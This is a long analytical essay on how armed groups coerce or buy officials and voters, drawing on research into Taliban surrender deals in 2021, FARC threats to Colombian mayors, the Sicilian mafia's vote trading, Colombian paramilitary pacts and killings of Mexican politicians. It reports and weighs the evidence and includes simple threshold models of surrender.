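According to *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023), a report to Congress by the American inspector general for Afghan reconstruction (SIGAR), the Taliban usually blocked the roads to a post before negotiating. A military leader or a member of their Invitation and Guidance Committee then telephoned the commander. One district police chief in Wardak province said he had received more than ten such calls. He surrendered his command centre and weapons on May 11, 2021, after local elders mediated.

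Elders could get inside a besieged post and vouch for the Taliban's promises. In Laghman province, elders spent ten days negotiating with the commanders of seven outposts, with different elders for each commander, and told them that no reinforcements were coming. At least 120 soldiers and policemen left their weapons behind and went safely to the provincial centre. The Taliban had picked many of these elders because they sympathised with the group, and some commanders learned to refuse to talk to them. Other elders seem mainly to have wanted to keep the war out of their villages.

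The Taliban also pressured soldiers through their families. In Paktia province, they told soldiers' mothers that their sons would die unless they came home. Mosque loudspeakers near army bases announced an amnesty. Pro-Taliban social media carried a version with a threat that the Taliban would "surely be happy to kill" anyone who refused the amnesty, and a taunt that nobody had come to help the soldiers during a month of siege.

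The payments were small. In Khairkot district the Taliban gave each man who surrendered 5,000 afghanis, about $60, to get home, and in Ghor province they gave 500 to 1,000. In Kandahar they offered $150 to anyone from the government who surrendered and joined them. A police commander there named Bacha had gone without pay and had been retreating for three months. He asked a Washington Post reporter whether the amount had changed, and his men leaned forward to hear the answer.

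The model of Dal Bó and colleagues implies that an official has more reason to settle for a small bribe if he is in danger or has little to lose by accepting. Bacha was in danger, and he had little to lose because he was not being paid.

Men who surrendered often received a letter of pardon. In Shahristan district, every former government employee got one for the journey home. After Herat fell, Taliban members sat in the former governor's office writing amnesty notes, some valid for only a few days. One member said about 3,000 people had received amnesty, according to an AFP report published by 24 News HD, *Afghan soldiers seek Taliban amnesty after fall of Herat*. In return, soldiers pledged not to fight the Taliban again, an analyst said in TRT World's *The Taliban is convincing Afghan forces not to fight them*.

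### Why one surrender led to the next

*Taliban force growing number of Afghanistan forces to surrender*, a New York Times report published in The Irish Times, describes each collapse as already feeding the next by May 2021. It counts at least 26 outposts and bases in four provinces, including four district centres, that had surrendered after talks since May 1. According to Clark, local officials, especially those short of food or ammunition, had to decide whether theirs would be the last district standing in the province.

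Suppose that a commander who surrenders goes home alive, and call that outcome 0. If he fights and the neighbouring posts hold, he keeps his job, which is worth 2 to him. If he fights and the neighbours give up, the Taliban surround and kill him, which is worth −10. With q as the chance that the neighbours hold, he fights only if

2q − 10(1 − q) > 0

So a commander will hold out only if q, the chance that his neighbours will hold out too, is above 10/12, or about 83 percent. If he puts that chance at 75 percent, he surrenders even though he thinks they will probably hold out, and his surrender gives them a reason to do the same.

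The threshold depends on how far he trusts the pardon. If he expects a 30 percent chance that the Taliban will kill him after he surrenders, surrendering is worth −3 to him, and he fights whenever q is above about 58 percent. A believable amnesty therefore persuades even commanders who are fairly confident in their neighbours to surrender.

Small differences between commanders can also decide how far a collapse spreads. If the first of ten commanders will surrender on his own, the second once one other has, the third once two others have, and so on, all ten surrender. If the second commander is slightly braver and waits for two others, only the first surrenders, even though no one else has become braver.

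Zurmat, a district in Paktia, is an example of this kind of dependence between two neighbours. Eleven of Paktia's 14 districts fell to the Taliban in late June and early July 2021, most of them in the six days from June 19. Zurmat's district centre had been under siege for almost two months. The district governor, Abdul Rahman Zurmatai, told Ruttig and Sadat that he had 45 policemen, 12 intelligence staff and 14 militiamen against more than 500 Taliban. An army battalion of about 120 men was based a kilometre away.

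Elders approached both the governor and the battalion. Zurmatai refused a deal, but local elders said the battalion arranged its own, which left the Taliban free to concentrate on him. He gave up on July 1. The next day the soldiers drove to Gardez with one light weapon each, leaving their heavy weapons, ammunition and other vehicles behind. Taliban fighters on motorbikes escorted them along a road that had been cleared of mines. Ruttig and Sadat could not get the army's version.

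The Taliban also tried to shape commanders' expectations by posting pictures of captured weapons and buildings and by falsely telling them that the Americans had secretly agreed to give the Taliban particular districts. The secrecy of the Doha talks made such claims hard to check. A former senior official told SIGAR that unpaid policemen left after hearing this story along with an offer of forgiveness and 5,000 afghanis. The official said the soldiers beside them assumed the police had made a deal, expected to be "butchered" and ran too.

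Expectations can also help a district resist. In 2019 an assembly in Mirzaka, another Paktia district, decided to keep the Taliban out and threatened to punish anyone who helped them. The agreement lasted into 2020. But Mirzaka was on the main road to the border, and in June 2021 it became the first district in the province to fall, after heavy fighting and a ten-day siege.

### Did most places fall by agreement?

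SIGAR says the Afghanistan Analysts Network "concluded" that most provinces fell through deals. In van Bijlert's compilation, that is the opinion of one interviewee, a civil society activist in Ghor. The compilation as a whole describes a mix of deals and fighting that varied from place to place, including fierce fighting around several northern capitals even where the final handover was quiet.

Accounts of the same place also conflict. Clark reported in July that the Taliban had entered Spin Boldak, on the Pakistani border, after heavy fighting. But a resident said there were no big clashes because a deal had already been made. The resident said the Taliban used loudspeakers to tell policemen who were still shooting that their commanders had surrendered. In Sheberghan, one resident thought the city had been sold with the help of local people, while another described a quick assault after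 six weeks of fighting outside.

The sources also disagree about who made the important deals. The Washington Post traces them upwards from the villages. Oxford Analytica's *Afghan collapse has political, not just military cause* puts more weight on national politicians. By its account, Rabbani, a leader of the Jamiat-e Islami party, used Iranian mediators to arrange a managed takeover of the northeast in exchange for a place in the next government, and his loyalists in the security forces then began surrendering. Other Afghans blame the presidential palace. A resident of Faizabad and an official in Ghor both said that Kabul had ordered troops to retreat, though defeated officials have an obvious reason to claim that their superiors made a deal.

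The American record has gaps too. The Defense and State Departments denied SIGAR access to their staff, and SIGAR's section on surrenders relies heavily on press reports. The Afghanistan War Commission, which reports to Congress, will not publish its final report until August 2027.

### What else broke the army

According to VOA, SIGAR's May 2022 interim report called the American withdrawal the "single most important factor" in the collapse. The final report lists it first among six short-term causes. *Lessons from the Collapse of Afghanistan's Security Forces*, published by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, says that the failure had many causes and that assessments of armies should give more weight to morale.

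Several of these causes made it more dangerous for a commander to fight on. According to *Afghanistan's conflict in 2021 (2)* (Clark, 2021), American aircraft dropped 7,423 weapons in 2019 but only 1,631 in 2020. Almost half of the 2020 total came before the Doha agreement. The Afghan air force was supposed to fill the gap, but it lost three quarters of its American-contracted mechanics between April and June 2021. Helicopters that contractors had repaired within 24 hours now went to Dubai for weeks or months. Without aircraft, isolated posts ran out of food and ammunition. In Jaghatu district, the soldiers were drinking rainwater by the time the Taliban attacked.

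Other causes made help less likely to arrive. Journalist Charlotte Bellis told SIGAR that one official learned shortly before the collapse that Kandahar city had 700 policemen, not the 14,000 he had believed. A former finance minister also blamed "ghost" soldiers, who existed only on the payroll. A former acting defence minister said the army had none but conceded that the police did. In 2021, President Ashraf Ghani replaced almost all the army corps commanders and more than half of the country's district police chiefs, so many officers barely knew their superiors. According to Myers's (2022) summary of SIGAR's findings, *Afghan government didn't think US would actually leave, report finds*, his government had also wasted time because it did not think the Americans would really go.

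Distrust of Kabul could cause defections even without a withdrawal. In 2015, when about 9,800 American troops were still in the country, Ghani refused to appoint the police chief tribal elders in Uruzgan province had requested. Nearly 200 security posts fell over the following months as police there changed sides.

A government doesn't always fall when its foreign ally withdraws. After the Soviet army left in 1989, President Najibullah stayed in power for three years, until Moscow stopped funding him. Ghani's government fell while American money was still arriving. Clark says this is partly because the Soviet Union spent its last years in Afghanistan building up its ally, while the United States undermined its own.

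The deals probably would have worked much less well without these other causes. The Taliban had been offering them for more than a year before the withdrawal, with modest results. Comparing the two periods is an imperfect test, because the Taliban also held back from a general attack on district centres until the Americans were leaving. Still, the offers seem to have changed less than the commanders' expectations of who would win. Clark points out that the Taliban's own government collapsed just as suddenly in 2001, when they looked like the losing side.

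### Whether the Taliban kept their promises

While there were still districts to take, the Taliban had a reason to honour pardons, because a commander who heard that others had died after surrendering would be more likely to fight. In Zurmat the Taliban honoured pardons at first. By mid-July former policemen were walking freely in the bazaar, and the Taliban had asked the mayor and several department heads to return to work. These officials were closer to being co-opted than the soldiers who went home, although by then the Taliban were the local government.

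In Spin Boldak, some soldiers and policemen who had received pardon letters later fired on the Taliban from their homes during a government counterattack. The Taliban already had their addresses from the pardons and arrested them all, according to a resident, who had heard that about a hundred were killed. These men had broken their side of the deal, but in Qala-e Naw, a resident said, Taliban fighters killed 10 to 12 people after the amnesty for various reasons, including personal feuds.

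After Kabul fell, the Taliban no longer needed to persuade officials to surrender. Human Rights Watch reported in November 2021 that the Taliban had used registration for the amnesty to identify former members of the security forces, and had then executed some of them. In June 2025 the Taliban repeated the promise of amnesty to Afghans abroad, including those who had served the Americans, while reports of detentions and killings persisted, according to JURIST's *Taliban official promises amnesty for returning Afghans amid US travel ban* (2025).

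The men who surrendered in 2021 could not have known how long the Taliban would honor their promise of a pardon. Many probably doubted it would last, but an uncertain pardon was better than fighting without ammunition.

### The FARC's ultimatum to Colombian mayors

In its ultimatum of June 2002, the FARC threatened 463 mayors and offered them nothing for complying. Within two months, 222 of them had resigned. There were two killings in that time, fewer than one for every hundred mayors who had stayed, so most of those who left were reacting to what the FARC might do next.

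A mayor's danger also depended on what the other mayors did. Suppose the FARC could kill ten mayors in a year. If all 463 stayed, each would face a risk of about 2 percent. With 222 gone, the risk to the rest would be about 4 percent, and if only 20 stayed, it would be 50 percent. But the police can guard 20 mayors much better than 463. The figures here come from Dal Bó and colleagues, who give only totals. A rush of resignations after each killing or resignation would suggest tipping, but totals can't show whether that happened.

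The FARC were nowhere near taking over the country, but mayors did not have to expect a guerrilla victory to give in. Fear of assassination was enough to make almost half of those threatened resign. The FARC got less from this than the Taliban got from their deals, since a mayor who resigns does nothing more for the people who threatened him, though Dal Bó and colleagues note that his successor may be more sympathetic to them.

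The Taliban needed Afghan officials to believe that staying at their posts could get them killed, as in Colombia, and that the Taliban would win. A Taliban letter of pardon protected its holder only where the Taliban were in charge, so it was worth having only if the official expected a Taliban victory. Officials who expected one also saw no point in holding out for a counterattack.

Some of the Taliban's methods did not themselves involve force. An unpaid policeman might have gone home for $60 from anybody, and a group with no fighters could have spread the rumour about a secret American deal. But the rumour frightened people because Taliban fighters were nearby, and people needed the Taliban's pardon only because the Taliban could hurt them.

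## Voting records in Sicily and Colombia

Unlike the Taliban, which needed most officials only once, a mafia that makes its money from public contracts needs friendly politicians for decades. It can get them by delivering votes. These deals are secret, so researchers have looked for signs of them in public election results.

Comparing towns with and without a mafia is not enough to show how the mafia affected voting. De Feo and De Luca (2017), in *Mafia in the ballot box*, studied the Christian Democrats, the party that the Sicilian mafia mostly supported after the Second World War. Between 1946 and 1992 the party averaged 42.7 percent of the vote in Sicily's mafia towns and 45 percent in the others. This gap does not establish that the mafia reduced the party's vote, because the party may have wanted the mafia's help most where the party was weak, and the two kinds of town differ in many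 other ways.

Researchers therefore follow changes over time, as Hidalgo and Lessing did in Rio. They check whether results shifted more in a group's territory than elsewhere once the votes it could deliver became more valuable or the group entered politics. The same pattern can also appear if voters there changed their minds for their own reasons, turnout rose among people who already liked the party, or the party was spending more public money there.

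### The Christian Democrats' pact with the mafia

After World War II, many mafiosi backed a movement for Sicilian independence. When it failed, several bosses turned to the Christian Democrats, who dominated Italian governments for the next four decades. The mafia had no ideology of its own, and between 1958 and 1961 it supported a coalition that kept the Christian Democrats out of Sicily's regional government.

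Antonino Calderone, a mafioso who became a state witness, said the mafia could deliver 75,000 to 100,000 votes in the province of Palermo alone. He counted 1,500 to 2,000 members and credited each with about 50 relatives and friends who would vote as the member asked. The total would have been between a tenth and a fifth of the province's voters, depending on the year.

The electoral system gave bosses a way round the secret ballot. A voter chose a party and could also name up to four candidates from its list. If a list had 25 names and a boss wanted votes for one of them, a voter could add three of the other 24 in 2,024 different combinations, enough to give everyone at a polling station his own. Anybody watching the count could then tell whether a particular voter had obeyed. Nobody knows how often bosses did this. They also had simpler checks, such as watching who went to vote and comparing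 the town's total with what they had promised. In a 1991 referendum Italians cut the number of preferences to one, which reformers had argued would make votes harder to trade.

In return, the mafia got building permits and contracts. Around 1960, when Salvo Lima and Vito Ciancimino were making their careers on Palermo's city council, the city issued thousands of planning permissions that benefited mafia families. Leonardo Messina, another mafioso turned witness, told a parliamentary committee that "the ultimate goal is public procurement contracts". He said he wasn't worried by politicians who denounced the mafia at rallies, because everybody did it and it was a farce.

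The mafia also wanted lenient courts and laws. An Italian court found that Giulio Andreotti, seven times prime minister, had made himself available to mafiosi until the spring of 1980. By the time of the ruling, that offence was too old to punish, and the court acquitted him for the later years.

### When the Communists caught up

A party that is certain to win has little reason to pay for votes. In De Feo and De Luca's model, two parties bid for the mafia's help, and the mafia moves more votes the more it earns for each. The governing party always wins the auction because office is worth more to it, but it has to match the most its rival would pay. That price is

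p = 2/3 − (4/9) × θ

where θ is the governing party's built-in advantage with voters. If θ falls from 0.3 to zero, the price rises from 0.53 to 0.67, and the mafia delivers a quarter more votes.

Italy's Communists were a distant second to the Christian Democrats until the 1970s, but between 1958 and 1983 the gap between the two parties outside Sicily shrank by about 17 percentage points. Parliament's lower house allocated its seats from national totals, so the Christian Democrats could replace a vote lost in Turin with one won in Sicily. De Feo and De Luca asked whether the party did better in mafia towns than in other Sicilian towns as the gap narrowed.

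The study identified mafia towns from a 1987 report by the Carabinieri, Italy's military police, which named the main mafia families and the towns where they were based, about 80 out of 370. The report leaves out towns that a family controlled from a neighboring town, and the mafia may have grown in some towns because friendly politicians had protected it there. The study therefore also used a 1900 map by Antonino Cutrera, a police inspector, which graded the mafia's strength in each place from zero to three. It kept only the part of the 1987 pattern that the older map predicts, since a party founded in the 1940s can't have influenced where the mafia was in 1900.

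With the 1987 list alone, a 17-point fall in the Christian Democrats' mainland lead goes with a gain of about 3.5 points in mafia towns relative to other Sicilian towns. Adding the 1900 map raises the estimated gain to about 13 points. De Feo and De Luca trust the larger figure more, but it depends on the assumption that the old mafia towns would otherwise have reacted to the Communists' rise as other towns did, which nobody can fully test.

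Turnout did not rise more in mafia towns, so the party was not simply mobilizing existing supporters, and the extra votes came mostly from parties of the left. The result holds after adjusting for the number of parishes, which matters for a Catholic party, and when only mafia towns and their immediate neighbours are compared. The gap between two smaller parties had no such effect. In Senate elections, where votes counted only within Sicily, the effect was too weak to distinguish from chance, which fits the idea that the mafia was selling votes to replace those lost on the mainland.

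Thirteen points would mean 60,000 to 102,000 votes in Palermo province, close to Calderone's estimate. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Calderone was describing all the votes the mafia could move, whereas the 13 points are the extra votes it moved because competition had increased. The calculation also treats the whole province as a mafia town. De Luca told the American Economic Association that people in Italy know the mafia shapes some votes but never know how many.

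The evidence on what the mafia received is weaker. Construction employed an average of 12 percent of the workforce across Sicily, and as competition grew, this share rose by an extra 1.4 to 4.5 percentage points in mafia towns. This would fit the mafia receiving building permits and contracts as a reward. But the effect disappears when each mafia town is compared with a neighbouring town, perhaps because builders live in one town and work in the next.

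### Killing politicians before elections

The mafia also tried to influence elections by killing people. According to De Feo and De Luca, it murdered 56 politicians, trade unionists and journalists in Sicily between the end of the Second World War and 1992. In *Organized crime, violence, and politics*, Alesina, Piccolo and Pinotti (2019) found that violence against politicians jumps before elections in Italian regions with organized crime, especially when the result is uncertain. Until 1993, there were 4.3 more political murders than average in years when the two main coalitions had equal chances of winning, according to Bocconi University. From 1994, most seats were filled through single-member districts, and the violence moved to districts that either side could win.

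This timing is hard to explain by quarrels over money or territory, which would not be expected to follow the electoral calendar. After the killings, parties that the mafia opposed received fewer votes, perhaps because voters were frightened or because the party had lost the man who organized its campaign. Sicilian members of parliament also did less against the mafia, judging by a large collection of parliamentary debates, most clearly in the parties that had traditionally opposed it. Unlike parties that were bought with the mafia's votes, these politicians gained nothing from their silence except perhaps their safety.

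### The 1987 warning and the murder of Salvo Lima

In 1987 the bosses of Cosa Nostra, the Sicilian mafia, met to decide how to vote. Hundreds of mafiosi were on trial in Palermo, and the organization's leader, Totò Riina, complained that the Christian Democrats were not helping. According to Baldassare Di Maggio, a mafioso who later testified for the state, the bosses decided to support the Socialists to "send a slap" to the Christian Democrats. One boss won an exception for individual Christian Democrats who were still friends.

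The Mafia can punish a party without violence by moving its votes elsewhere, as a trade union could. Doing so did not stop the Palermo court from convicting 342 people in December 1987, and Italy's highest appeal court upheld most of the verdict in January 1992.

On March 12, 1992, less than four weeks before a general election, gunmen on a motorcycle killed Salvo Lima near his home outside Palermo. Lima was a member of the European Parliament and Andreotti's most important ally in Sicily. Courts later convicted Cosa Nostra's leaders of ordering the murder, and former mafiosi testified that Lima was killed because he had failed to get the convictions overturned.

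The mafia withdrew its votes and then murdered Lima, which suggests that more than exchanged favours held the pact together. Killing him could not reverse the judgment, but in the reputation model of Dal Bó and colleagues, a group gains by punishing one official if others are watching. Christian Democrats already had reason to be afraid, since Cosa Nostra had murdered Piersanti Mattarella, the party's president of the Sicilian region, in 1980 after he tried to clean up public contracts. Lima had therefore probably worked for years with both votes and the threat of violence in mind.

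Neither was enough to get the mafia what it wanted in the end. Lima could influence building permits in Palermo, but he could not make the highest court acquit hundreds of people. Lima's murder alone is weak evidence of how a pact worked for 40 years, and the bosses may have had a second motive for it, because Andreotti hoped to become Italy's president that spring.

### A reward for doing nothing

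Corruption scandals destroyed the Christian Democrats soon after Lima's death. Buonanno, Prarolo and Vanin found that from 1994 Forza Italia, the businessman Silvio Berlusconi's new party, tended to do better in Sicily's mafia towns. Unlike the Christian Democrats' gains, this advantage did not depend on how close the national contest was.

*The Quiet Payoff* (Carrozzo Magli, Righetto and Schiavone, 2025) investigates what the mafia received. Italian courts can confiscate a mafioso's house, but the government decides whether a town council, the police or a charity gets it. If the house stays empty, the clan can move back in. Hardly anyone notices when a government fails to reassign a building, so delay would be a safe way to repay a clan.

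Researchers scored each Sicilian town on how much confiscated property the government reassigned after each election, from −1 (a large backlog and nothing reassigned) to 1 (everything reassigned). They then compared towns where Forza Italia's candidate for parliament narrowly came first with towns where he narrowly came second. In mafia towns, a narrow win lowered the score by about 0.2, roughly half the usual variation between towns. In towns without a mafia, the drop was half as large and could easily be chance. But the two estimates are too imprecise to show that the effect differed between mafia towns and the others.

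In towns with fewer than 5,000 voters, there were also about 30 percent more narrow wins than a smooth distribution would produce. The excess suggests that somebody was adding votes until the candidate came first. It also weakens the comparison, because towns the candidate narrowly won may no longer be similar to those the candidate narrowly lost. And since the seat depended on the vote across the whole district, the argument holds only if the government rewarded towns individually.

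Their second test, based on the 1987 warning, uses the Christian Democrats' losses in each area between 1979 and 1987 as a measure of how many votes the mafia could move. In mafia areas, bigger losses went with fewer reassignments, but only when Berlusconi was in power. However, these losses predict later support for Forza Italia just as strongly in areas without a mafia, so the measure must partly reflect ordinary voters who had left the Christian Democrats. Nationally, most of the party's losses came in 1983, four years before Riina gave his order.

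De Feo and De Luca's figures raise further doubt about how many mafiosi obeyed him. They found that the Christian Democrats gained the most extra votes in mafia towns in the elections of 1983, 1987 and 1992, and the last two came after the order. The exception for friends may have covered many candidates.

Carrozzo Magli and colleagues found a pattern that a deal would explain, but no record of a deal. Bureaucratic delay and short-staffed councils also leave many confiscated houses empty.

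### The Ralito pact

In 2001 leaders of the AUC, Colombia's national organization of right-wing paramilitaries, met politicians at Santa Fe de Ralito in the north of the country. Together they signed a secret document that called for the "refounding of the country". The signatures gave each side evidence that could ruin the other. Several of the politicians later went to jail.

Paramilitaries and politicians made other pacts like Ralito. Acemoglu, Robinson and Santos (2013), in *The Monopoly of Violence*, describe a meeting in the eastern plains in 2000 where a paramilitary leader offered all the candidates for governor and mayor his support in exchange for jobs, contracts and a share of municipal money. In two towns in the department of Magdalena, 417 local politicians agreed to back the paramilitaries' candidates for Congress in 2002.

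The paramilitaries then produced the votes in several ways. In San Onofre, a leader known as Cadena put the names of the town's councillors in a bag and drew two. According to a resident, he said he would kill those two, and other people chosen at random, if his candidate lost. Elsewhere the paramilitaries frightened people into staying home so they could stuff the ballot boxes, or collected identity cards and voted in their owners' names. A former head of information services at the presidential intelligence agency testified that he had written a program to list voters by polling station, which let the paramilitaries add ballots for people who had not voted.

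### The 2002 and 2006 elections

Acemoglu and colleagues used newspapers and police reports to measure paramilitary presence as the number of attacks per 1,000 inhabitants between 1997 and 2001. They stopped in 2001 so that the measure would predate the elections they were studying. They then followed the vote share of "third parties", new parties outside the Liberals, the Conservatives and the left. Many of these new parties had links to the paramilitaries.

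| Municipalities | Third parties' average Senate vote, 1991–1998 | 2002 and 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Most paramilitary attacks (top quarter) | 21.4% | 52.7% |
| All others | 26.0% | 45.0% |

Third parties gained vote share everywhere, but they gained about 12 points more where the paramilitaries were most active. Measured from 1991, the extra gain was about 16 points in both 2002 and 2006. After adjusting for poverty, geography, drug crops and earlier voting, it was about 12 points in 2002 and 8 in 2006.

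Some of this growth may have begun before Ralito, since third parties had already gained about 5 points more in these areas by 1994, or about 2.5 after the adjustments. But a count of attacks misses places that the paramilitaries controlled so completely that they no longer needed to attack anyone, which would make the estimate too small.

Voting did not shift consistently in areas with many guerrilla attacks, although the FARC was also armed and controlled territory. Armed control alone doesn't change election results if the group has no preferred candidate.

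President Álvaro Uribe, elected in 2002 and 2006, also did better in paramilitary areas than the previous winner had, especially in 2006. Acemoglu and colleagues say there is no direct evidence that he had a formal alliance with the paramilitaries, and he later extradited 14 of their leaders to the United States. Some voters may have been rewarding him for persuading the paramilitaries to demobilize.

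### Arrests and votes in Congress

The *parapolítica* scandal broke after police in 2006 obtained the computer of a paramilitary leader known as Jorge 40, which contained details of more than 500 murders and many contacts with politicians. By May 29, 2009, 36 members of Congress had been arrested, another 39 were under investigation and 11 had been found guilty, together almost a third of the legislature. Colombian courts have since convicted dozens of legislators, including Mario Uribe, the president's cousin. Salvatore Mancuso, a paramilitary commander, had said that 35 percent of Congress was elected in areas the paramilitaries controlled.

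The arrests are a check on the voting data. Among senators' party lists, those that got 10 percentage points more of their votes from paramilitary areas had about 14 points more of their senators under arrest. Two of the three senators most dependent on those areas had already been found guilty. The check isn't fully independent, though, because strange results in the 2002 election helped draw investigators' attention.

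Legislators elected with these votes were also useful to the paramilitaries. In 2005 Congress debated the Justice and Peace Law, which set the terms for paramilitaries who disarmed. Committees had rejected two clauses, one cutting sentences by 10 percent and another treating paramilitaries' crimes as sedition. Sedition is a political crime, and Colombia does not extradite people for political crimes. Senators who got a larger share of their votes from paramilitary areas were more likely to vote to restore the clauses. Adjusting for party membership weakens the link by about a third and leaves it less certain. The six senators who had advised the Senate to restore the clauses included Mario Uribe and two others whom courts later convicted.

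The same senators were more likely to vote for letting the president run for a second term, even compared with others in their own party. Of the 20 senators who relied most on votes from paramilitary areas, all but one of those who voted supported it. A senator might have voted this way to repay a debt, or because he agreed with the president and the paramilitaries had chosen him for that reason. The second explanation would not require a bargain after the election.

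The Supreme Court, which had investigated most of the politicians, ruled that the paramilitaries' crimes were not sedition, so the paramilitaries did not get everything they had voted for.

### Fear, favours and standing

Election returns can show that votes shifted but not why, so researchers need other evidence to distinguish frightened voters from grateful or loyal ones. De Feo and De Luca argue that a church or a union can guide its own members, but only a group with a reputation for violence can influence outsiders. But if each mafioso brought in 50 relatives and friends, as Calderone claimed, the mafia could have moved as many votes in Palermo as their study estimates without threatening any strangers. Many of those relatives and friends probably voted out of loyalty, or because a cousin had found them a job on a building site. However, the mafioso's standing rested partly on his known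 capacity for violence, and his firm may have won the building contract because others were afraid to bid.

Fear was probably a bigger factor in Colombia. Parties that barely existed in some places won huge shares of the vote there within one election, and loyalties seldom change so fast. Acemoglu and colleagues did not find that the gains were largest where guerrillas had also been active, as would be expected if people had voted mainly out of gratitude to the paramilitaries for driving the guerrillas out. Some residents may still have been grateful.

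In both countries, as in Rio, the violence used to secure votes mostly targeted voters and rival candidates. A group that could not hurt anyone might still offer a politician the votes of its members, their relatives and people who owed it favours. It would struggle to win over anyone else, because it could not punish a stranger who took its money and voted as he liked.

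## Data on murdered mayors and candidates in Mexico

Colombia's paramilitaries got friendly legislators elected mainly by frightening voters and rival candidates. Mexican gangs more often attack the politicians themselves, and since 2000 they have probably killed several hundred mayors, former mayors and candidates. It is usually hard to find out who ordered a murder and why.

### Who counts the attacks

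All the counts rely mainly on news reports. Gutiérrez-Romero and Iturbe built the database used in *Why are Mexican politicians being assassinated?* (2023) from news archives and government reports. It lists 503 victims, including 148 former mayors, 99 sitting mayors and 69 candidates or people seeking a nomination. Lee's *Organized Crime, Local Politicians, and State Capacity* (2026) covers only attempts on the lives of sitting mayors and reports 85 deaths over nearly the same period. The counts therefore differ even for sitting mayors, whose murders are hard to overlook.

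Other researchers also count kidnappings, threats and failed attacks. Trejo and Ley's *High-Profile Criminal Violence* (2019) covers the first years of President Calderón's war on the cartels. After the 2021 elections, the civic group Data Cívica set out to record such attacks in a database called Votar entre Balas ("Voting between Bullets"), with data beginning in 2018. *Democracia vulnerada*, by Animal Político, Data Cívica and México Evalúa, describes the database. The consulting firm Integralia made a separate count for 2025.

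| What the researchers counted | Years | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Murdered politicians and close collaborators | January 2000–June 2021 | 503 |
| Attempts to kill sitting mayors | 2002–2021 | 163 |
| Attacks on officials, candidates and party activists (Trejo and Ley) | 2006–2012 | 311 |
| Attacks on the same kinds of victim (Votar entre Balas) | 2018–2023 | About 836 |
| Attacks on anyone in politics or government (Integralia) | 2025 | 382 |

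Newspapers named the attackers in only 9.5 percent of the events in Votar entre Balas. For the rest, the compilers look for features of the attack that suggest organized crime. Gutiérrez-Romero and Iturbe say the media blamed organized crime for 82 percent of the murders in their data, often because a group of men had used high-calibre weapons. The two percentages measure different things, since a reporter can describe a gang-style shooting without knowing which gang did it. Such a shooting may also not be the work of a gang, because a landowner or a political rival can hire gunmen.

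### The count since 2024

Integralia's *Violencia política en 2025* (2026) reports 382 attacks in 2025, including 188 murders. It compares this total with figures from Votar entre Balas, which counted 79 attacks in 2019 and 399 in 2024, a presidential election year. The year after a presidential election is usually calmer, as 2019 was, but 2025 had nearly as many attacks as 2024. Part of the increase from 2019 to 2025 may be because the figures come from different sources. Nearly four fifths of the 2025 cases involved municipal politics. Cases peaked in May, just before judicial elections and local elections in two states.

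Threats also drove candidates out of the 2024 campaign, including 217 women in the state of Zacatecas, according to ACLED's *Five key takeaways from the 2024 elections in Mexico* (2024). ACLED, which tracks political violence worldwide, reports that women candidates received more threats than men.

On November 1, 2025, a gunman shot dead Carlos Manzo, the mayor of Uruapan in Michoacán, at a Day of the Dead festival. Manzo, elected as an independent, had spent months demanding that the federal government fight the cartels harder. His widow, Grecia Quiroz, succeeded him, and Integralia lists threats against her among the year's most notable cases.

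Gallegos (2026), in *Asesinan a 11 alcaldes del país en tan sólo 21 meses*, counted 11 mayors murdered in the 21 months to mid-June 2026. One of the latest was a mayor in Oaxaca, the second local official shot in that state within 48 hours, according to Diario de Yucatán's *Asesinan a balazos a alcalde* (2026). Ortiz (2026), in *Al menos tres alcaldes han sido asesinados durante este 2026*, reported that at least three sitting mayors had been murdered in 2026 by July 22. Cuarto Poder's *Crece violencia hacia políticos y aspirantes* (2026) gives a newspaper's count of 33 attacks and 28 deaths in five states by mid-July. At least five of the cases involved people who wanted to run in the 2027 elections or whose neighbours expected them to.

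Such counts reveal little about motives. In January 2026 gunmen attacked Valentín Lavín, the mayor of Temoac in Morelos, who hoped to run for the state legislature, but he was unhurt. In March Sandra Rosa Camacho, a critic of Lavín's government and a possible candidate for mayor, was murdered. In July attackers killed Lavín. One gang may have killed both, two gangs may each have killed the other's ally, or the killings may have had nothing to do with gangs.

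### Do cartels choose unprotected towns?

Trejo and Ley argue that cartels began murdering local politicians, whom they had long preferred to bribe, because Calderón's government gave less help to states governed by its political opponents. Cartels saw that officials in those states were easy targets, and a cartel that subdued a town hall gained influence over policing, taxation and much of the local economy.

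Chicago Policy Review's *Drug Cartels, Politics, and Violence in Mexico* summarizes their estimates. Attacks were 4.3 to 4.8 times as likely where both the mayor and the governor opposed the president's party as in states his party governed. Municipalities run by his own party were still 2.8 times as likely to suffer attacks if the governor was an opponent. The chance of an attack rose by about 61 percent during local election cycles, but attacks on federal politicians fell by 44 percent during federal ones. This is good evidence that cartels wanted control of town halls and had little interest in seats in the national Congress.

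The evidence about protection is weaker. The left, which was furthest from Calderón's party, governed only a few states, including Michoacán and Guerrero. Both had aggressive cartels, so a difference between states could look like a difference between parties. Gutiérrez-Romero and Iturbe studied murders from 2000 to 2021 and found no clear link with party, but their estimate is too imprecise to show whether one exists. In their simpler model, murders of sitting mayors were about 43 percent lower when the mayor's party also held the governorship and the presidency, but this difference could be due to chance. They also left out the threats and kidnappings that Trejo and Ley counted.

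Manzo's murder fits the theory only partly. He had no national party behind him, but he did have federal guards.

### Pipelines and arrests

Gangs in Mexico also drill into fuel pipelines and sell the fuel cheaply in nearby towns, in broad daylight. A mayor who runs the local police would almost certainly notice. Gutiérrez-Romero and Iturbe therefore expected gangs to care most about who became mayor near a pipeline, especially when fuel was expensive.

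They followed each municipality month by month and measured its exposure by dividing its distance from the nearest pipeline by the price of fuel. A one-unit rise in this ratio multiplied the expected number of murdered candidates by 0.23, a fall of 77 percent. (Their text calls it a fall of 23 percent, which misreads the ratio.)

This result is less convincing than it looks. The method follows each town over time, and a town's distance from the pipeline never changes, so the ratio of distance to price changes only when the fuel price does. If the price rises from 10 to 20 pesos a litre, the ratio falls from 10 to 5 in a town 100 kilometres away, but only from 0.5 to 0.25 in a town 5 kilometres away. The estimate therefore implies that expensive fuel increases the danger most, in proportion, in towns far from pipelines, whereas fuel theft should increase it most in towns near them. The estimate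 may partly reflect that gangs killed more candidates in later years, when fuel also cost more.

Sitting mayors seemed to be in danger for a different reason, which was that the authorities were arresting and killing gang members. Each additional gang member arrested or killed multiplied the expected number of murdered mayors in the following month by 2.36. This estimate applies only to municipalities where at least one mayor was murdered during the period, because the method excludes all the others.

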